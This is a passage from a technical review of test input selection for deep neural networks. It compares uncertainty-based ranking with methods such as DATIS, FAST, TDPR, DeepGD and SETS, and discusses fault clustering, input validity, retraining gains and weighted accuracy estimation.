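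Asgari and colleagues deliberately left out models that generate code or text. A generated program is a long sequence of tokens, with no single class probability to rank by. Several different programs may also be correct, so a misprediction has to be defined differently. Their results apply to language models used as classifiers, the largest of which has about seven billion parameters. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether uncertainty helps testers find faulty programs written by a code model.

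## Studies of when uncertainty ranking fails

In most of the pools described so far, the model most often got wrong the inputs with the most uncertain predictions. But predictions can also be uncertain and correct, or confident and wrong. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built pools of each kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* and measured how many mispredictions eight selection methods found in them.

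### Building the misleading pools

Hu and colleagues used ten networks, two for each of five datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. A genetic algorithm altered ordinary test images until the network's output met certain conditions. For the three ten-class datasets, these were:

- *Correct but uncertain*: the predicted class is right, its probability is at most 0.5, and it leads the second class by at most 0.01.
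- *Confident but wrong*: the predicted class is wrong and has a probability above 0.95.

Some thresholds differed for the datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, for example, a probability of only 0.5 was enough to count the model as confident in a wrong class.

The algorithm keeps 200 variants of an image and changes their contrast, brightness, blur and noise over up to 200 rounds, favouring the variants closest to the target. To make a confident error, it first raises the probability of the second class until the prediction is wrong, then raises the network's confidence in the wrong class. A limit on the change to any pixel is meant to keep the object recognisable.

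Hu and colleagues then added altered images equal to 10% of the original test set, and the tester could label the same number of images. For a test set of 10,000, this means 1,000 altered images and 1,000 labels. The table gives TRC averaged over the ten networks, and the last column gives the share of the added confident errors that each method found.

| Method | Original pool | Correct but uncertain images added | Confident errors added | Share of added confident errors found |
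|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive test selection | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MCP | 0.47 or 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| TestRank | 0.25 or 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
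| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The paper gives two different original values each for MCP and TestRank. Its headline figure for confident errors, an average fall of 39.80%, is based on the higher values and is therefore doubtful. The figures for least confidence and DeepGini are not affected.

### Correct but uncertain inputs use up the labels

When correctly classified but uncertain images were added to the pool, the TRC of least confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.09, which is worse than random selection. A fall of this size was almost inevitable because Hu and colleagues added as many misleading images as there were labels. If all of these images ranked above the ordinary ones, the tester would find no mispredictions. If they had added only 200, at most 200 of the 1,000 labels could have gone to misleading images. The experiment shows that the ranking can fail completely,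 but not how often this happens in practice. On a calibrated model, about half of the predictions with a confidence of 0.5 would be wrong, whereas here the network was right on every added image that met the conditions.

Adaptive test selection and PRIMA held up best. Adaptive test selection favours inputs whose three highest class probabilities differ from those of the inputs already selected, so the inputs it selects are not all near-ties between classes. PRIMA makes small changes to the inputs and the network, and learns to rank inputs from how the predictions respond. Hu and colleagues suggest that these changes did not alter the predictions on many of the added images. Both methods are slow. On one CIFAR-100 network, adaptive test selection took 5,081 seconds to rank the pool, while least confidence took less than 3.

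Retraining on the selected images also lowered the accuracy of 55 of 80 networks when the data included uncertain images that the original network had classified correctly. Part of this loss probably comes from the study's design too, because Hu and colleagues put half of the altered images in the set they used to evaluate the retrained networks. The original network had classified these images correctly by a tiny margin, so almost any retraining could make it misclassify some of them.

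### Confident errors stay at the end of the queue

The fall in TRC from about 0.70 to 0.45 with confident errors has a different cause. TRC divides the number of mispredictions a method finds by the budget or the number of mispredictions in the pool, whichever is smaller. Adding 1,000 mispredictions can increase this divisor even if the method finds exactly as many as before. The counts below, calculated from the networks' accuracy and DeepGini's TRC, show that the divisor grew while the number found stayed roughly the same.

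| Network | Mispredictions in the original pool | Found by DeepGini | Found after adding 1,000 confident errors | TRC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 113 | about 107 | about 110 | 0.95 and 0.11 |
| SVHN, ResNet20 | 415 | about 303 | about 300 | 0.73 and 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 861 | about 465 | about 460 | 0.54 and 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 2,828 | about 630 | about 630 | 0.63 and 0.63 |

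(The traffic sign results do not fit this pattern. On one network, DeepGini's TRC rose from 0.63 to 0.79, which the added images cannot explain because DeepGini selected none of them.)

Inputs that the model predicts correctly but with high uncertainty waste labels, and the tester notices because most of the selected predictions turn out to be right. With confident errors, the tester still finds the usual number of mispredictions and has no sign that another 1,000 remain in the pool.

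A larger labelling budget helps little in finding high-confidence errors, because ranking by least confidence places a misprediction after every input with lower confidence. If 8,000 of 10,000 photographs have a top probability below 0.99, the tester must label more than 8,000 photographs to reach an error made with a probability of 0.99. If the model's most confident prediction is wrong, the tester must label all 10,000 to find that error.

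Random selection found 9% of the added confident errors because it labelled 9% of the pool. A tester can look for such errors by reserving some labels for a random sample of the confident predictions. After the tester labels the 1,000 least confident images, 10,000 would remain, at least 1,000 of them mispredicted, and a random sample of 100 from the 10,000 would include about ten errors. Finding no errors would give only limited reassurance, because if 3% of the remaining predictions were wrong (300 images), a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

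### An ensemble that was uncertain about the wrong cells

Hu and colleagues made their misleading inputs on purpose, but a ranking can also fail on ordinary data. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) describe such a case in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*. They trained small networks to recognise four types of bone marrow cell from measurements of gene activity, and compared three ways to estimate uncertainty:

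- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs
- a Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference, also with 100 runs

Each method predicted the class with the highest average probability. Its uncertainty score was the standard deviation of that class's probability over the members or runs. The test set had 3,600 cells, so the most uncertain tenth contained 360. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the approximate share of all errors that a tester would find by labelling that tenth. Random selection would find 10%.

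| Method | Error rate in the whole test set | Error rate in the most uncertain tenth | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1.1% | 0.6% | about 5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1% | 6% | about 60% |
| Bayesian neural network | 1.2% | 11% | about 90% |

All three methods were about 99% accurate, so the difference is in how they ranked the cells. Most misclassified cells were on the border between two types, activated CD4+ T cells and natural killer cells, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty was concentrated there. But of the tenth of cells that the ensemble scored as most uncertain, 93% were activated CD4+ T cells from across the whole type, so its score distinguished that type from the others rather than difficult cells from easy ones.

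This could happen because the ensemble members gave quite different probabilities to cells that they all classified correctly. The ensemble was right 99% of the time, but its average confidence was only 0.75. An invented example with five members and two classes shows the effect.

| Cell | Probability of "T cell" from each member | Standard deviation | Least confidence of the average | Members predicting "T cell" |
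|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical T cell | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.141 | 0.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Cell on the border | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.49 | 3 of 5 |

The standard deviation ranks the typical cell first, even though all five members agree on its type. Least confidence and a count of dissenting members both rank the border cell first. The failure in the genomics data is therefore evidence against ranking by the spread of an ensemble's probabilities, not against ensembles in general. Mutual information would probably not have helped, since Saran and colleagues found that it ranked the ensemble's test cells much like the standard deviation (a Kendall correlation of 0.86). The entropy of the average ranked them less similarly (0.69), so it might have done better.

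The problem also did not extend to their other data. In predicting which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA, any two of the three methods shared on average between 69 and 88 of their 100 most uncertain sequences. However, the Bayesian network needed longer training, and in some runs it never reached the accuracy of the other methods. On a harder task with 27 proteins, discarding its most uncertain 35% of predictions raised average precision (how well a model ranks the true examples of a class) only from 0.20 to 0.22.

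### DATIS: checking the prediction against labelled neighbours

Any repair for confident errors has to use information that the model's output lacks. DATIS, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, takes it from the correct labels of similar training inputs, as described earlier, and ignores the class probabilities. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give the full calculation. With z for an input's internal features and τ for a scaling constant, a neighbour t of the test input x has the weight

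w_t = exp(−‖z(x) − z(t)‖² / τ),

and the support for a class is the total weight of the neighbours with that label, divided by the total weight of all the neighbours. The score is then

DATIS score = (highest support for any other class) / (support for the predicted class).

Suppose the model classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat with a probability of 0.99. Of its five nearest training photographs, three show dogs and have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two show cats and have weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The support is 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", so the score is 3 and the photograph moves towards the front of the queue. The calculation does not use the probability of 0.99. DATIS can also correct the opposite failure, in which the model is right but uncertain. If the model gives "cat" only a slightly higher probability than any other class for a photograph of a cat, and all five neighbours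 are cats, the score is 0.

DATIS can reveal a confident error only if the features place the input near training examples of a class other than the predicted one. If the features come from the model under test, and that model represents hairless dogs much as it represents cats, the training photographs nearest to a hairless dog will be of cats. They will support the wrong prediction, and the error will stay at the end of the queue.

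Li, Xu and colleagues report that DATIS outperformed 15 other methods on eight combinations of data and network. The *DATIS* code repository lists two image datasets and two text datasets, so the tests went beyond photographs. In the independent comparison on fine-tuned models described earlier, DATIS was the second most frequent runner-up, which supports its value on corrupted images. (A second step removes selected inputs that are close to one another and may reveal the same fault.)

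### FAST: removing features that correct predictions do not need

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of confident errors inside the network. In *FAST*, they measured how much each internal feature contributes to the network's confidence. Some features made almost no difference to confident correct predictions of a class, but raised the confidence of wrong ones. FAST switches these features off before computing the uncertainty score:

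1. For each class, collect training examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence (the threshold is 0.9).
2. Set one feature in a late layer to zero and measure how far the average probability of the correct class falls. Repeat this for every feature in the layer.
3. Mark the features with the smallest falls, for example the lowest 5%, as unnecessary for that class.
4. For a new input, find the predicted class, set the features marked for that class to zero, and run the remaining layers again.
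5. Compute DeepGini or another score from the new output.

A two-class network might give a photograph of a dog logits of 6 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.953 and DeepGini is 0.090. If a marked feature, such as one that responds to a sofa in the background, contributed 2.8 to the "cat" logit, removing it lowers that logit to 3.2. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.55 and DeepGini rises to 0.495. For a real cat with the same logits, where the feature contributed 0.1, removing it raises DeepGini only to 0.099.

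The example also shows that the method can miss a reversed prediction. If the whole 6 came from the marked feature, the new logits would be 0 and 3. The network would predict "dog" with a probability of 0.953, and DeepGini would be 0.090 again. A reversal caused by removing a few unneeded features is strong evidence of an error, but the score would not change. A tester could catch such cases by also checking whether the predicted class has changed.

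Chen and colleagues tested FAST on eight image classifiers, using DeepGini as the underlying score. The table gives average APFD.

| Pool | DeepGini | Monte Carlo dropout | Nearest-neighbour smoothing | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.854 |
| Corrupted images | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.736 |

FAST had the highest APFD on all eight networks with original images and on seven of the eight with corrupted ones. At small budgets, it found about 10% to 18% more mispredictions than the ordinary uncertainty scores, depending on the dataset. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off units at random, did not help here. FAST gained less on film reviews (0.697 to 0.705) and spoken commands (0.885 to 0.894).

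FAST improves the ranking in these results, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from confident errors. Chen and colleagues do not break down the mispredictions by original confidence, and FAST might gain as much from reordering moderately uncertain images. Running FAST on the pools of confident errors that Hu and colleagues built would be a more direct test.

FAST takes about two minutes per pool of 10,000 inputs. Most of that time goes to measuring the features, which the tester does only once per model. Removing between 3% and 10% of the features generally worked well, but APFD fell sharply at higher rates, and in early layers FAST sometimes did worse than DeepGini alone. The best rate varied between networks, so a tester may need some labelled data to choose it.

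### TDPR: how the prediction developed during training

A third fix uses the model's training history. *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces TDPR, which relies on the idea that as a network trains, its behaviour on inputs it gets wrong develops differently from its behaviour on other inputs. TDPR builds a learning trajectory for each test input, extracts features from the trajectory, and trains a model to rank inputs by those features.

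Suppose a developer saved a network at ten points during training. On one photograph, all ten versions predict "cat". On another, the first seven predict "dog" and the last three predict "cat", the final one with a probability of 0.99. The final version may give identical outputs for both photographs, but the second prediction looks less secure. However, if the network makes the same mistake from the start, the trajectory may look as stable as one for a correct prediction, and TDPR would have little information to distinguish them.

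Shen and colleagues report that TDPR outperformed seven other methods on eight combinations of data and network. The main obstacle to using it is that buyers of a finished model usually receive only the final version, and rebuilding the trajectories would mean retraining the network.

| Method | Failure it addresses | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| DATIS | predictions that similar training examples contradict, and correct but uncertain ones that they support | internal features and the labelled training data |
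| FAST | confidence that comes from features the class does not need | the network's internal layers and some labelled training examples |
| TDPR | predictions that look secure only at the end of training | versions saved during training, and labelled examples for the ranking model |

### What a metamodel needs in order to find confident errors

A metamodel can rank a confident error higher only if its inputs distinguish that error from a correct prediction. Least confidence and entropy are calculated from the class probabilities of the model under test, so two photographs with the same probabilities get the same scores, even if the model misclassifies only one of them. A metamodel given only these scores could not separate the two, even with more labelled data or a more flexible formula.

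The disagreement count can separate such photographs if the ensemble members do not share the error, which is why it worked well on the adversarial images in Demir's experiments. It might also work on the images that networks confidently misclassified in Hu and colleagues' study, because the genetic algorithm adjusted each image to one network, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The results for PRIMA and TestRank suggest that learning from labelled errors is not enough by itself to find confident errors. PRIMA found 7% of the added confident errors, slightly fewer than random selection. TestRank averaged 14%, but only because it found 87% on a single SVHN network; on the other nine networks it averaged about 6%. Hu and colleagues recommend combining the model's output with features of the input itself, and checking that a learned predictor can detect these harder errors before relying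 on it.

A metamodel could use measures from both DATIS and FAST, such as the support for the predicted class among a test input's neighbours, or the loss of confidence when FAST removes features. It would still need labelled examples of confident errors to learn how to weight these measures, and an ordinary test set contains few. Adding more information may not help. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues added image features from a separate network, VGG-16, to MetaSel, its performance did not improve, possibly because the logits already contained the useful information.

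## Do the selected inputs reveal real defects?

Most of the experiments described so far count mispredictions, and many call each one a fault. But developers want to repair the weaknesses that cause mispredictions, and users are harmed only when the whole system fails.

One set of test inputs can contain more mispredictions than another but reveal fewer faults. Suppose a tester tries two selection methods and labels 100 inputs from each. The first selection contains 50 mispredictions, all of them cats that the model took for dogs for the same reason. The second contains only 30, but they come from six separate weaknesses, such as poor recognition of animals at night and confusion between small aeroplanes and birds.

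Which selection is more useful depends on what the developers need. If confusion between cats and dogs causes half of the model's errors, fixing it could raise accuracy more than fixing all six weaknesses in B. A fault count weights a weakness that affects 400 photographs the same as one that affects four.

A misprediction doesn't always cause a system failure. Suppose the model controls a pet door that should open for cats and stay shut for dogs. If the door opens as soon as the model detects a cat in one video frame, a single misprediction lets a dog in. If the door opens only when the model detects a cat in eight out of ten frames, a single misprediction isn't enough, but a weakness that makes the model mistake one particular dog for a cat in every frame still lets that dog in.

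### Counting faults by clustering mispredictions

In a conventional program, a developer can often trace a failure to a particular line of code. Neural networks have no such lines, so researchers estimate the number of faults by grouping similar mispredictions. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, do this for images in four steps:

1. Run VGG-16, a network pretrained on a large photo collection, on every mispredicted image and record its internal features.
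2. Add the image's correct class and predicted class as two more features.
3. Compress the features into fewer dimensions.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and does not need to know their number in advance.

Each cluster counts as one fault. They score a selection by its TRC, with clusters in place of mispredictions.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a cluster has a single cause by retraining models on 85% of one cluster, then testing them on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They did this for three clusters in each dataset. Clusters contain only inputs that the model originally got wrong, so the accuracy gains below are roughly the share of those errors that retraining corrected.

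| Data | Gain on the rest of the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles | 87% | 19% |
| Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Retraining helped far more within a cluster than outside it, so clusters are a better guide to distinct faults than single mispredictions. But this doesn't establish that each cluster represents a unique fault, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. Inputs are clustered by similarity, so training on some of them would probably help with the others even if their errors had several causes. Retraining also corrected between 16% and 32% of the errors in other clusters. Some of these errors may share a cause with those in the cluster used for retraining, and others may have been so close to a decision boundary that any retraining could change the prediction.

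### Does uncertainty ranking keep finding the same fault?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty ranking worked like selection A on film reviews, finding many more mispredictions than random selection but not many more clusters. This pattern did not appear on digits. The table averages their results for three digit classifiers and four film-review classifiers on the original test sets, over budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

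| Method | Digits: mispredictions | Digits: clusters | Reviews: mispredictions | Reviews: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.1 | 0.9 | 20.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepGini | 60.8 | 9.7 | 63.6 | 2.7 |
| Distance-based surprise | 61.2 | 10.7 | 120.5 | 2.2 |
| Distribution-aware selection | 2.8 | 0.4 | 33.1 | 6.9 |

On the reviews, DeepGini found three times as many mispredictions as random selection but slightly fewer clusters. Distribution-aware selection, which takes uncertain inputs from the in-distribution part of the pool and random ones from the rest, found the most clusters but only about half as many mispredictions as DeepGini. Testers looking for separate weaknesses in a text classifier therefore have some reason not to rely on uncertainty alone.

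Some of the cluster counts that Zhang and colleagues report are impossible. In one malware experiment, random selection found an average of 0.25 mispredictions but 4.25 clusters. One of the steering experiments has a negative count, and two film-review experiments on different data have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods. None of these results is in the table, but they make small differences in the cluster counts hard to trust.

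### DeepGD: searching for uncertain and varied inputs

DeepGD tries to find many mispredictions with different causes. It gives each candidate selection two scores. The first is the average DeepGini score of its images. The second, *geometric diversity*, treats each image's VGG-16 features as a vector and measures the squared volume that the vectors span:

geometric diversity = det(F Fᵀ),

where each row of F contains the features of one image. With two images and two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square and have a diversity of 1. The more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) spans an area of 0.1, so its diversity is only 0.01.

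There are far too many possible selections to check them all, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 700 random selections and improves them over 300 generations. In each generation, it combines the most uncertain images from pairs of selections and replaces a few images that add little uncertainty or variety. At the end, it takes the selections that no other selection beats on both uncertainty and variety, and picks the one closest to the best value of each.

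Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six image classifiers, each with an estimated 85 to 187 faults. The table gives the average number of faults each method found across the six classifiers.

| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.5 | 29.7 | 44.1 |
| Distance-based surprise | 29.3 | 60.7 | 80.8 |
| Adaptive test selection | 41.6 | 77.5 | 96.1 |
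| DeepGini | 41.5 | 77.8 | 98.7 |
| Least confidence | 43.3 | 80.7 | 101.5 |
| DeepGD | 46.3 | 84.7 | 105.0 |

With 100 labels, least confidence found nearly four times as many faults as random selection, so most of the inputs chosen by uncertainty ranking on these image classifiers clearly did not expose the same weakness. DeepGD found only three or four more faults than least confidence on average. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend DeepGD mainly because it was the most consistent method. On one digit classifier, for example, DeepGini found 28 faults with 100 labels, while least confidence found 41 and DeepGD found 42.

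Even this small lead may be partly an artefact of the evaluation. DeepGD selects inputs with diverse VGG-16 features, and the researchers count faults by clustering the same kind of features. A selection that covers more of the feature space will tend to reach more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to real weaknesses. Counting faults with features from a different network would be a fairer test. The researchers also compared versions of the genetic algorithm on two of the six networks they then used for the main results.

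Selecting inputs for diversity without considering uncertainty helps little in finding faults. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, selection by geometric diversity alone found an average of 3.95 clusters, compared with 4.01 for random selection.

### SETS: the same two aims with less computation

DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds per selection in the original experiments, and DeepGini took about five. A few minutes of computing is cheap compared with labelling hundreds of images, but the time rises steeply with the size of the budget. SETS, a method from Nanjing University, keeps both aims and replaces the genetic search with a short procedure:

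1. Rank the pool by uncertainty and keep three times as many inputs as the budget allows.
2. Divide these inputs by uncertainty into as many groups as there are labels.
3. From each group, take the input with the best combination of uncertainty and difference from those already selected.

With 500 labels, SETS keeps 1,500 photographs. If the groups are equal in size, it then chooses one photograph out of every three. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of photographs it keeps, rather than with the square of that number. However, SETS cannot select anything outside those 1,500, so it will miss the same confident errors as plain uncertainty ranking.

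The code repository for GIST-NJU's *SETS* describes experiments on DeepGD's six networks and two larger ones, with 30 repetitions of each method. The developers report that SETS was about 43 times faster on average and still found more faults. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, timed both methods as rivals to a new one of their own. (Dadkhah and Briand are also co-authors of *DeepGD*.)

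| Data and budget | Margin | SETS | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3% | 2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 959 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 9,067 seconds |
| ImageNet, 3% | 70 seconds | 67 seconds | 2,644 seconds |
| ImageNet, 20% | 70 seconds | 7,091 seconds | 233,744 seconds |

On ImageNet, DeepGD's search had to be cut from 300 generations to 10, and the largest selection still took almost three days. The full search would have taken more than 80 days. SETS took about two hours, which is practical for a single selection but much slower than selecting by margin.

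### Are the most uncertain inputs valid tests?

A misprediction reveals a defect only if the input has a correct answer that we could reasonably expect the model to give. The blurred photographs discussed earlier may have no such answer, and the same is true of a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call such inputs truly ambiguous and treat them as a separate danger from out-of-distribution inputs. Uncertainty ranking tends to place truly ambiguous inputs near the top.

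Automatically generated inputs make it harder to tell whether a failure reveals a real defect, because the inputs may be invalid. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that all three test generation techniques it examined produced many invalid inputs, which also inflated coverage scores. *Validity Matters* compared 11 uncertainty metrics and found that entropy and ensemble-based metrics correlate with the validity of generated inputs. A high uncertainty score may therefore come from an unrecognisable image rather than a weakness in the model.

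The risk of invalid inputs may increase as models improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier study in which Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge artificial inputs that had caused errors. Inputs generated for a high-quality model were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a low-quality one. An accurate model gets most recognisable images right, so a generator may have to distort an image heavily to cause an error.

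Suppose 500 selected photographs include 300 apparent mispredictions, but people cannot recognise the subject in 90 of those. That leaves only 210 errors that developers can learn from. Testers can identify the unrecognisable photographs by letting labellers answer "cannot tell", and report them separately. An automatic filter would reduce the labelling work, but it may use similarity to the training data as its test of validity. It would then remove clear photographs of unfamiliar subjects too, such as the hairless cat in the earlier example, and these can reveal real gaps in the training data.

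### What retraining shows about the selected inputs

If selected inputs reveal weaknesses that developers can repair, training on them should make the model more accurate on new inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 selected images to each training set, retrained the networks and tested them on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered versions of the test images. Training on the images selected by DeepGD produced 38% of the accuracy gain available from training on all the altered images, compared with 30% to 32% for least confidence, DeepGini and adaptive test selection.

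Much of this gain may come from further training rather than the selected images, because the researchers had deliberately trained some of the networks below their full potential. One digit classifier, LeNet-1, gained 11.1 percentage points on the original test set after they added DeepGD's 300 images to a training set of 60,000. It gained exactly as much when they added all 10,000 test images, and about 10.4 points with the other three methods. Retraining with 300 random images, or with none, would have shown how much the selection contributed.

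Zhang and colleagues included random selection, which usually led to more improvement than DeepGini. On the nine classifiers with original test data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.26 points with randomly selected inputs and 0.87 points with inputs selected by DeepGini. Random selection did better on eight of the nine.

Part of this difference comes from how they measured improvement. They evaluated each retrained model on the inputs left in the pool, from which DeepGini had removed many of the mispredicted ones. For LeNet-5, about 81 of the 132 mispredicted inputs remained after DeepGini's selection, so accuracy could rise by at most 0.82 points. About 131 remained after random selection, so accuracy could rise by up to 1.33 points. The actual gains were 0.45 points for DeepGini and 0.96 for random selection, or roughly 55% and 72% of what was possible, so random selection still did better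 after this adjustment.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating the models on a separate set of images. They expressed each method's gain as a percentage of the gain from labelling every candidate image. The table averages these percentages over all the budgets they report.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 55.4% | 28.7% | 16.1% |
| SETS | 46.7% | 38.7% | 28.3% |
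| DeepGD | 57.4% | 33.1% | 22.0% |
| Concept-based selection | 79.1% | 52.0% | 38.5% |

Their own method, concept-based selection, uses a model that relates images to text to describe each image by its ten closest concepts, such as "standard poodle". It fills the first tenth of the budget with the images that have the smallest margins. It then moves down the uncertainty ranking and accepts only images that make the mix of concepts more varied. The method's lead suggests that near-duplicates among the uncertain images limit what a model can learn from them.

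Even so, retraining is a noisy measure of how useful the inputs are. On CIFAR-10, selecting by margin achieved 73% of the possible gain with a 5% budget but only 47% with a 20% budget. The larger selection contains all the images in the smaller one, so it cannot reveal fewer weaknesses. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest that the networks forgot some of what they had learned. A poor retraining result may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the selected inputs.

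### Correcting the accuracy estimate

Accuracy measured on inputs selected for high uncertainty underestimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool, because the tester chose likely errors. In the running example, if the model mispredicted 275 of the 500 selected photographs, its measured accuracy would be 45%, although it is right on 92% of the pool. Labelling more photographs from the top of the ranking reduces the bias slowly, and the bias disappears only when the tester has labelled the whole pool.

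As with the code models, a tester can correct the bias by selecting inputs at random with unequal but known probabilities. If photograph i has a probability π_i of selection, each misprediction in the sample counts as 1/π_i mispredictions:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/π_i over the mispredictions found) / (number of inputs in the pool).

A misprediction with a selection probability of 0.2 enters the sample one time in five and then counts as five, so it contributes one on average. The same is true of every misprediction, whatever its probability, so the expected total is the true number of mispredictions in the pool. Statisticians call this weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

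Suppose the tester splits the pool into the 2,000 photographs on which the model is least confident and the other 8,000. The model mispredicts 600 photographs in the first group and 200 in the second. The tester randomly picks 400 photographs from the first group and 100 from the second, and labels them.

| Group | Selection probability | Mispredictions found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
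| Less confident | 0.2 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| More confident | 0.0125 | 3 | 80 | 240 |

The estimate is 840 mispredictions, or an accuracy of 91.6%. Without the weights, 123 errors in 500 labels would give an accuracy of 75.4%. The weighted estimate is also nearly as precise as one from a simple random sample of 500, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points compared with 1.2. The random sample would contain only about 40 mispredictions. Most of the uncertainty in the weighted estimate comes from the second group, where one more misprediction changes the estimate by 0.8 points.

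The correction requires every input to have some chance of selection. If a tester labels only the top 500 photographs, the others have no chance of being selected, and weights cannot replace the missing information about them.

Omitting the correction may also explain a result for DeepEST, a method designed to find mispredictions and estimate accuracy from the same labels. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy estimates for classifiers were off by 22.68 points on average. However, they describe calculating every method's estimate directly from the selected inputs. If they left out DeepEST's weights, the error reflects its intentionally unrepresentative selections rather than a flaw in its estimates.

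### From uncertain predictions to system failures

The definition of a misprediction is partly arbitrary for a self-driving car, because a steering network outputs an angle and the tester has to decide how large an error counts. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. An error of 10 degrees in one frame may be harmless if the next prediction corrects it, while a series of smaller errors in the same direction can take the car off the road.

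*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether uncertainty rises before the whole system fails. The experiments used a driving simulator and a network that uses camera images to keep a car in its lane. The data included more than 70 simulations and 250 failures. Some failures occurred in unfamiliar conditions such as snow or darkness, and others came from defects that researchers had deliberately put in the network.

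The driving network doesn't output class probabilities, so its uncertainty was measured by how much its predictions varied across repeated dropout runs or across the members of a deep ensemble. An alarm threshold was set from ordinary driving, and uncertainty was then checked against it in the period before each failure. Both methods warned of most failures several seconds in advance. They detected 6% to 15% more failures than two earlier monitors, one based on how well a network could reconstruct the camera image and the other on which parts of the image the driving network attended to.

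Deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. The best method had an F3 score of 94%. This score combines precision P, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall R, the share of failures detected, and gives recall more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R).

The F3 score alone does not show how often a driver would receive an unnecessary warning. If the monitor raised no false alarms, a score of 94% would mean that it detected about 93% of failures. But a monitor that detected 98% of failures would have almost the same score if 30% of its alarms were false.

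These results link uncertainty to failures that matter, but they do not test input selection directly. Grewal and colleagues used uncertainty to warn of a failure while the car was driving, not to choose images for people to label. Failures caused by snow, darkness or deliberately damaged networks may also produce clearer warning signs than a rare mistake on an ordinary road.

None of the studies discussed here provides evidence from deployed systems. They rely on existing datasets, generated inputs and simulators. In a direct test, testers would label the most uncertain inputs from one deployed system and the same number of randomly selected inputs from a comparable one. After developers repaired the weaknesses found in each, the testers would count how often each system failed.
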